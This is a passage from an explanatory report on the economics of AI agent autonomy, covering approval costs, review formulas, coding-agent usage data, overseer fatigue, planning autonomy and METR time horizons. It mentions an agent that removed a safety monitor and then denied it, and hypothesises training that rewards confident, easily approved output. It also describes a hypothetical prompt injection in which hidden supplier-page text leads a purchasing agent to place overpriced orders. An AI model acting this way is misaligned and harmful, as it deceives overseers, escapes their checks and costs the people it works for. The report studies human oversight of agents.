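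The saving also depends on the order of the work. In another of their examples, a firm has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, because no single step is worth prompting and checking. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and saves about 13% of its time. Demand for execution autonomy can therefore differ between firms that do the same tasks in a different order.

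Demand for execution autonomy can also rise suddenly. Demirer and colleagues model a workflow with one easy step and one hard step as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI until quality reaches 0.5, then gives it the easy step. At about 0.92, the firm adds the hard step to make a chain, so nobody checks the hard step on its own. Between these thresholds, better AI only reduces the number of retries. A firm could therefore show no interest in unsupervised AI for years, then adopt it after one new model.

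### Where the chain model is too generous

The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking the last output takes the same time however many steps produced it. In the 90% example, the chain is faster than single checks only if each extra step adds less than about 2.9 minutes of checking. If the final check took as long as three separate checks, the chain would take 16.5 minutes and single checks would be faster. Long checks are a real concern in programming, where AI can write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months, until AI tools were writing most of their code.

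The model also assigns no cost to AI runs, as with extra use under a flat subscription. Where firms pay per token, a failed chain wastes money as well as time.

Another assumption is that steps fail independently. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help predict its later ones. In records of both coding sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark, predictions that used past errors were better than matched predictions that didn't. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place and later reported that some setup was missing, although it was in files the agent had read. Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the error labels in the coding data are provisional.

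Clustered errors are a limited problem for the chain formula, because it needs only each step's success rate when the earlier steps have gone right. Once one step fails, the attempt has failed, whatever errors follow. Clustering is a bigger problem for retries. An agent that misunderstood the task once may well misunderstand it again, which would raise the expected number of attempts above what the formula implies. Clustering also matters a great deal if errors do damage before anyone checks, which the chain model leaves out.

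### Three tests of the model

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of workflows. One came from O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. O\*NET doesn't put the tasks in order, so they had a language model do it. The other was a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, with the steps in the order practitioners had recorded. The researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to find out which steps AI does.

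The model predicts that AI steps will come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in random rearrangements of the same steps. The runs were still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half were a single step.

AI should also be more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the step just before or just after. The increase was 4 to 6 points after they adjusted for differences between kinds of occupation or task. With that adjustment, steps two places away made no clear difference.

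The third prediction is that AI does less of the work where the steps that suit it are scattered. This held in the business processes. In the occupations, the estimates were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the order of the occupational tasks was a language model's estimate. They present all three results as associations, not proof of cause.

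The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence about execution autonomy. The data show whether AI did a step but not whether a person checked the result before the next one. Three consecutive AI steps would count as a chain of three even if a user approved each one.

### The cost of an unreviewed mistake

In the chain model, a mistake only leads to another attempt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book on the law and economics of data, describes a hypothetical mistake with worse consequences. A manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent follows them. It places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would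 probably have placed only one bad order.

Their formula balances this kind of harm against the cost of review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, because errors spread through other unreviewed actions, and β measures how much. The average cost per action is

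T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves c_r per extra action and adds h(1 + 2βa) of harm. The best share is where the two are equal:

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

The firm should review nothing if the result is above 1 and everything if it is below 0. If a review costs $1 of somebody's time and one action in a thousand goes wrong, h is 0.3 of the review cost when a mistake costs $300 and 0.8 when it costs $800. The table uses the book's value of 1.5 for β.

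| Expected harm, as a share of review cost | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost if the firm reviews everything | Cost at the best share | Cost if it reviews nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | $1.00 | $0.73 | $0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | $1.00 | $0.99 | $2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

(The book describes the harm in its low-stakes case as a third of the review cost, but its answer of 0.78 corresponds to 0.3. A third would give 0.67.)

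When h is 0.3, reviewing every action wastes 27 cents per action, while reviewing none costs only 2 cents more than reviewing the best share, so a busy firm will probably not bother to find that share. When h is 0.8, reviewing everything costs less than a cent more than the best policy, and reviewing nothing doubles the cost. According to this formula, demand for execution autonomy should be strong in low-stakes work and almost absent once the expected harm gets close to the cost of a review.

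Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities, so the formula only shows which considerations matter. The formula also assumes a reviewer catches every harmful action. If she catches half, reviewing an action prevents only half the harm for the same money, and fewer actions are worth reviewing. A firm will also count only the harm it expects to pay for. If the agent's mistakes mostly hurt customers or strangers, the firm will leave more actions unreviewed than would be best for everyone.

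### What users of coding agents choose

Anthropic, which sells agents, published the largest body of data on how people use approval in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper covers sessions with Claude Code and about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

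Some of this increase may come from differences between users rather than from people learning to trust the agent. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and casual users who disliked it may have left.

About 73% of tool calls by the customers' agents appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a human, though some customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This fits the chain model, in which approval costs more as the number of steps grows, although a cautious supervisor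 might choose to be more involved in complex tasks. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans would, by default, no longer ask a person to approve each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A separate program checks the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

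The announcement contains several signs of demand. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. These users had to change a setting to stop the prompts, and many gave up a safeguard to do so, which is better evidence of demand than a favourable survey answer.

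Among business customers who adopted automatic mode, users shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). Taken at face value, this means that switching back would reduce adopters' output by a fifth. This is the closest available estimate of the output lost by withholding execution autonomy, but it is not a very good one. Anthropic sells the product and supplied the data. Customers also chose whether to adopt automatic mode, and teams that were already speeding up, or whose work was easy to hand over, were probably quicker to switch. The pull requests may also have become smaller or less useful. Many people had already turned off the approval prompts, so the figure doesn't compare approving every action with approving none.

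Independent surveys support the claim that people approve actions casually, and suggest that they sometimes do so without wanting to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, so there may be no single level of approval that suits the whole market. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable.

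For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue or time pressure. If they are right, a 97% approval rate shows that people dislike being asked, but not that they have considered the actions and found them acceptable.

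### Does approving wear people out?

Fatigue would also make the review a firm pays for less effective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to do their own work while watching it, and plans, commands and file changes arrive faster than anyone can read them. Since most requests are harmless, people begin to answer out of habit and find it hard to switch to careful thought for the one request that needs it. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills up. When a serious error appears, they are out of practice and have lost track of what the agent was doing.

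Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse, because developers use people's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce more of it. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed it.

Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbot users and developers' accounts of their own experience. Few studies have tracked people over months of supervising agents to measure whether they get worse at it. The general pattern is still plausible, since Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation, and it resembles the decline of the human partner in computer-assisted chess.

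Anthropic interprets its data more optimistically, suggesting that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would explain why automatic approvals and interruptions both rise with experience. If users had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

The increase in interruptions is evidence against the most pessimistic view, but it doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user may notice that an agent is slow and still miss that it is about to delete the wrong folder. Mitchell and colleagues would add that people are bad at monitoring because they have to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. One way to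 settle this would be to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many their regular users catch, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a routine safeguard.

Neither side thinks approving every action is a good safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, which amounts to a short chain of actions with a check at the end. The two sides disagree about whether people will still be competent to make that check.

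If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the pressure towards execution autonomy is self-reinforcing. As reviewers stop reading what they approve, approval takes as much time as before but prevents less harm. A firm that removes it then saves time and loses little protection, even if careful review would have been worth the time.

### Approval for some actions only

The review-share formula treats all actions alike, but a firm can choose which ones to review. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, and each approval takes ten seconds. Approving everything takes about 83 minutes. If only 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, approving those four takes 40 seconds. A cap that covers only irreversible actions can therefore have a tiny withholding cost, even where a cap on all actions has a very large one.

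Users seem to want agents to have limited autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, in addition to being reliable. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than allowing actions that were destructive or involved sensitive data. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points in a task rather than only at the end.

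One survey suggests that firms are giving up even selective approval. According to JumpCloud's *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, the share of organisations that require a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share that allow full autonomy for such actions rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for managing access to company systems, so it benefits from alarm about weak oversight, and such surveys often use loose definitions. But if the figures are even roughly right, firms either think the expected harm is small or don't expect to pay for it.

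The 0.8% figure also comes from a market in which almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers can undo most changes and test the result before anyone depends on it. An agent that answers customers' emails can't undo a reply once it is sent. A firm that requires approval only for irreversible actions would therefore still have to approve every reply this agent writes, and so pay for a check at almost every step.

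## Planning autonomy: deciding what to do

An agent that answers customers' emails may be free to send its replies but have no say in who qualifies for a refund. Its owner can write the refund policy, and the agent can apply it repeatedly without asking anyone. A firm that badly wants to stop approving replies may therefore not want software to set its policies, let alone choose its goals.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, treat demand for AI agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent only for what it gets them. Someone who uses an agent to shop for a gas grill wants the grill, so the agent is worth whatever it adds to the choice of grill, plus the effort it saves. If it decides that its user would be happier with a bicycle, it has produced nothing the user asked for, however skilled it is at shopping.

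Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this. Animals revise their ends as well as their means, which helps them adapt when circumstances change. But an animal usually changes its goals for its own benefit. The buyer of an AI agent gains from the agent's revisions only if they follow the buyer's wishes, in which case the agent is still serving the buyer's goal.

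### Stating a goal is work

Derived demand leaves agents a lot to plan, because people rarely state everything they want. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent may fail to learn its user's full preferences because the user can't articulate them completely or because the agent misreads what the user did say. Both problems get worse as preferences get more complicated. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple.

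A small calculation shows which decisions a buyer should hand over. Suppose it takes s minutes to tell the agent what to do about some detail. If the user says nothing, the agent guesses right with probability g, and a wrong guess costs r minutes to put right. Saying nothing is cheaper when (1 − g) × r is less than s, or

g > 1 − s/r

The times in this table are invented, but the pattern should be common.

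| Decision | Time to state it | Cost of a wrong guess | How often the agent must guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to call a file | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 50% |
| Which method to use | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 90% |
| What counts as done | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 95% |
| What the job is | 1 minute | 8 hours | 99.8% |

A buyer can state the aim of a job quickly, and getting it wrong is very expensive, so the buyer gains almost nothing by leaving it to the agent. The details are numerous and tedious to specify, and mistakes in them are usually cheap to fix. As agents improve, they will therefore take over the details first and then the method, while buyers will keep choosing the job for a long time.

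The calculation assumes that the user knows what she wants, which isn't always true. A shop owner might know only that she wants more profit, and would pay an agent to discover that late invoices are the problem. The agent might then decide to collect the invoices, which the owner would see as a means to profit. Shareholders treat managers in much the same way. So derived demand rules out an agent whose final goal differs from the user's, but it is compatible with an agent that makes nearly every decision about how to reach the user's goal.

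### Who decides in coding sessions

Anthropic's June study of Claude Code is the best evidence on how people divide these decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

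On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, roughly as the calculation predicts. The planning category combines decisions about aims with decisions about methods and completion, so the 70% figure doesn't measure the share of aims that people chose. For example, if a session had two decisions about aims and eight about methods and completion, a user who made both decisions about aims and five of the others would also score 70%.

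Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average. It took about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Handing over planning may let an agent work for longer without help, but people may also leave the planning to Claude on tasks that need many actions anyway.

Expertise made a bigger difference. The same kind of classifier rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work experts do and in their occupations. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated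 with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These results suggest that users who understand the problem contribute something Claude can't yet supply. Experts would therefore lose little from a cap on planning autonomy. Novices might lose more, since they are the least able to write a good plan, but they would need an agent that could plan well without much help.

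The success figures deserve some caution because a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

### Why users reject plans so much more often than actions

In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to reject it, so these rates don't show that people care thirteen times as much about planning as about execution. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ of plans, which is 39%.

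Inattention also keeps the 3% low. In a test Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, and only 13.6% blocked it. The 39% suggests that many people do read plans and often want something different.

Reading plans is also worth the time at that rejection rate. Suppose reading a plan takes two minutes, and a bad plan would take the user 20 minutes to sort out later. If the rejections are justified, reading saves a net average of 7.8 minutes per plan. For such a user, an agent that never showed its plans would be worse than one that did, so the withholding cost of this kind of planning autonomy is negative. Reading would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than 10% of plans were bad.

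### Agents that start work unasked

Coding sessions begin when a person types something, so they provide little evidence about demand for agents that take the initiative. Some of Anthropic's business customers run agents unattended. The self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work overnight to improve scores on its evaluations and leave finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Adobe has agents that build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Both companies give their agents a lot of execution autonomy, and Nuro's agents presumably choose which improvements to try, but the companies still set the goals.

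Personal assistants are a harder test, because their makers advertise initiative as the main attraction. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes a wave of them in autumn 2026, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and a product from the startup Instinct. They watch a user's inbox and calendar, point out things that need attention and sometimes suggest actions. Siegler, an investor and blogger, thinks earlier assistants lacked this initiative. In his view, people who can ask for anything often don't know what to ask, and a prompt from the assistant gets them started. He warns that people will turn the assistant off if its prompts are too frequent or creepy.

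EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports estimates that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days of its launch on 8 September, which only 11 other apps had done. But only 30% of US users were still using it after seven days. Meta also put an estimated 39% of its advertising spending into Muse in the first weeks of October, so the downloads partly reflect Meta's promotion.

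The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal figures that are more informative about initiative. Each week, over 4 million people used Muse and over 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt, so perhaps a quarter asked it for nothing. Some of them may have valued what it told them unasked, and others may have opened the app, looked around and left.

Acting without asking can require much higher accuracy than making a suggestion. An's survey of research on always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, organises the subject around the rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected disruption. If a useful reminder saves five minutes and every reminder takes one minute of attention, reminders save time overall as long as more than 20% of them are useful. Acting without asking avoids the interruption, but if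 a wrong action takes an hour to undo, the assistant has to be right more than 92% of the time to save time overall.

Developers can't yet optimise for this rule directly. An notes that mobile health apps can learn when to intervene by randomising their prompts and measuring a validated health outcome, but general assistants have no comparable outcome. If a company trained its assistant to maximise app openings instead, the assistant could easily take more initiative than its users want.

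### What people say they would hand over

Consumers say they are wary of agents that act for them. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a survey of 1,442 Australian adults by the market research firm Conjointly. Only 26% would consider using a personal agent, and half would not let one do any of ten common tasks without checking with them first. Among 1,385 Americans, the figures were 32% and 40%.

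| Task | Australians who would let an agent do it unsupervised |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Reserve a restaurant table | 17% |
| Book flights or a holiday | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |

The second row is surprising because negotiating requires more strategy than booking a table. A possible explanation is that people worry less about who chooses the method than about whether the agent knows what they want. Almost everyone wants a lower bill, but choosing a holiday, like choosing a house, involves many preferences. Money probably matters too, because a failed negotiation costs nothing and a bad booking may cost thousands.

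The question was about acting without approval, so it mixes execution autonomy with planning autonomy. Someone who refuses to let an agent book a table might still want it to notice an anniversary and suggest a restaurant. Opinions about agents also seem unsettled. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 18% called agents a good idea, fewer than half as many as would let them act. 8% of US adults used agentic AI.

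Behaviour in some consumer markets looks even less favourable. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use of agents and connects it to people not wanting to be "hyper-efficient at fun". This is an exception to derived demand, because for some people browsing places to stay is part of the holiday, and an agent that does it for them takes away something they enjoy.

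Workers have different incentives from consumers. An employee may hand over decisions more readily because the employer bears the consequences of mistakes, or may keep them because deciding what to do is the hardest part of the job to replace. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted limits on their agents as a condition for granting them more autonomy.

### OpenAI's rule for serving intent

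Developers have to decide how far an agent should go beyond its instructions. OpenAI addressed this on 29 October 2026 in a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five main values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

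*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that reject two extremes. One is a model that follows instructions only literally, which wastes its abilities in cases nobody anticipated. The other is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which substitutes its judgment for the person's. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has already made.

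This rule allows a good deal of initiative but leaves the user to set the goal. OpenAI applies the same principle to its own mission. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

The Spec is weak evidence about demand, because OpenAI has safety and legal reasons to write such a rule even if customers wanted something else. It also leaves the difficult cases open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about where interpretation ends and substitution begins. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing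 so, which is behavior few customers would pay for.

### Lasting preference or present reliability?

Customers do not want AI that chooses its own final goals, and they probably never will. Better reliability would not change this, because even a perfectly reliable agent is no use to its buyer if it has the wrong goal. Training AI for long tasks might still produce goals that nobody asked for, as a by-product.

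Demand for AI that chooses methods, sub-goals and standards of completion looks much more dependent on reliability. In coding, people now keep most of these decisions for themselves because a wrong approach can waste hours and they often disagree with the plans they see. Both reasons will weaken as agents get better at guessing what users want. Webster (2026) reports in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that experience with AI and pressure on people's time or circumstances predict who hands over control first. This is consistent with people becoming more willing to delegate as they use AI, although people who already liked delegating may have tried AI earlier.

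The most useful trend to track would be the share of planning decisions that users make, over several generations of models, for the same people doing the same kinds of work. If that share fell from 70% to 40% as models improved, users had probably been holding back because the models were unreliable. If it stayed at 70% while plan rejections fell to 5%, users would be keeping control even though they had little reason to distrust the plans. Researchers would also need to insert some bad plans to check that users were still reading them.

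Keeping the kind of work constant matters because the mix of work changes quickly. Over the seven months covered by Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%.

Leaving out unattended agents, as the June study did, could even make users' share of planning decisions appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose 40% of work moves to scheduled agents, for which users make only 20% of the planning decisions. The remaining interactive work would probably be the work that needs the most human direction, so users' share there might rise from 70% to 80%. Across all the work, it would fall to 56%.

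## Horizon: the length of task handed over

An agent that works overnight is useful only if it can get through a long job without going wrong. Its horizon is the length of job it can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would take. People also use the word in two other senses.

Running time is how long the AI works before it stops. The planning horizon is how far ahead the AI was trained to optimize results. Suppose a programmer would need two weeks to rewrite an old accounting program in a modern language. An agent might do it in three hours, and its training might have rewarded nothing beyond passing the tests at the end. The task length is two weeks, the running time is three hours, and the planning horizon is no longer than the job. YouTube's recommender picks a video in an instant, but its training took account of what viewers did later, so its planning horizon is longer than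 its running time.

Buyers pay for AI that can do long tasks, because a two-week job would otherwise take two weeks of a person's wages. They still want the AI to finish quickly, and would rather have the same program in one hour than in three. They also care about distant results, since code that nobody can maintain next year is a bad purchase. But they can usually get maintainable code by asking for practices that engineers already know work, without an AI trained on outcomes a year away. Training on distant outcomes helps most where results arrive slowly and nobody has good rules for getting them, as in keeping subscribers for years.

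### How METR measures task length

The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

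METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
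| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The last row comes from Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* and describes an early version of Mythos Preview that METR tested in March.

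The intervals are so wide partly because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Adding more long tasks is hard, according to a reply in the discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. METR's incomplete set of human timings had already taken several researcher-years, and most jobs that take a person 16 hours or more depend on colleagues or outside information, so they don't fit in a self-contained test.

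The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own doubling time is 196 days counting from 2019 and 89 days counting from 2024. A 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would grow to about 40 hours by early December at the slower pace, and to about 125 hours at the faster pace.

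METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR had the models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. So a buyer can't assume that an AI with a week-long horizon in programming could also spend a week working out what a company should research next.

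### If the chance of failure were constant

A 50% chance of success is too low for many jobs. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposed a simple way to convert one level of reliability into another in his 2025 paper *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however much it has already done. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

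p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% time horizon. Success decays like a radioactive material with a half-life of T. An AI with a 16-hour horizon completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. The same formula gives the longest task it could do at each level of reliability:

| Required success rate | Longest task if T is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
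| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 98% | 28 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

If this is right, buyers with high standards can hand over only jobs far shorter than the headline figure. Nobody can test the bottom row yet. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

The higher rows are easier to test, and they don't fit a constant failure rate very well. When METR first assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours (later lowered to 12) and an 80% horizon of about one hour. With a constant failure rate, the initial 80% horizon would have been 4.7 hours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR fits one two-parameter curve to all the results, so its 80% figure is not an independent measurement.

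Nguyen and Fithian, who were not testing Ord's formula, allowed the curve to take other shapes. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs. If the failure rate were constant, an AI with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at 95% of 2-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks.

Data from real work also don't fit the formula. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant, they would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. But the figures in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply that agents at the same company reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

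A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI can never do a quarter of jobs, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate on the rest. It would have no 80% horizon, even if its 50% horizon were a month. This is better for a buyer than a constant failure rate across all jobs, because a firm that learns which jobs the AI can't do can safely hand over much longer ones from the rest.

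### How often should somebody check?

Ord's formula is still good enough to estimate roughly how often a person should check a long-running agent's work. The calculation below illustrates this with invented costs.

Let λ be the number of fatal mistakes per hour of work, which under a constant rate is ln 2/T. A person checks the work every τ hours, and each check takes c hours. Checking therefore costs c/τ per hour of work. A mistake happens on average halfway between two checks and ruins everything from there to the next one, so mistakes cost λ × τ/2 per hour. The total is

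c/τ + λτ/2

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when they are equal:

τ = √(2c/λ)

With a 16-hour horizon, λ is about 0.043. If a check takes six minutes and an hour of lost agent work is as bad as an hour of lost human time, the best interval is about 2.1 hours. (Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress.)

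| 50% time horizon | Best interval between checks | Checking and lost work, per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1.1 hours | 11 minutes |
| 16 hours | 2.1 hours | 5.6 minutes |
| 64 hours | 4.3 hours | 2.8 minutes |

Quadrupling the horizon only doubles the interval between checks. It also halves the overhead, so each further quadrupling saves less. Going from 1 hour to 4 saves 11 minutes per hour of work, while going from 16 to 64 saves less than 3. Demand for longer horizons should therefore weaken as they grow, at least for jobs that a person can usefully check halfway through. METR reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to sort out.

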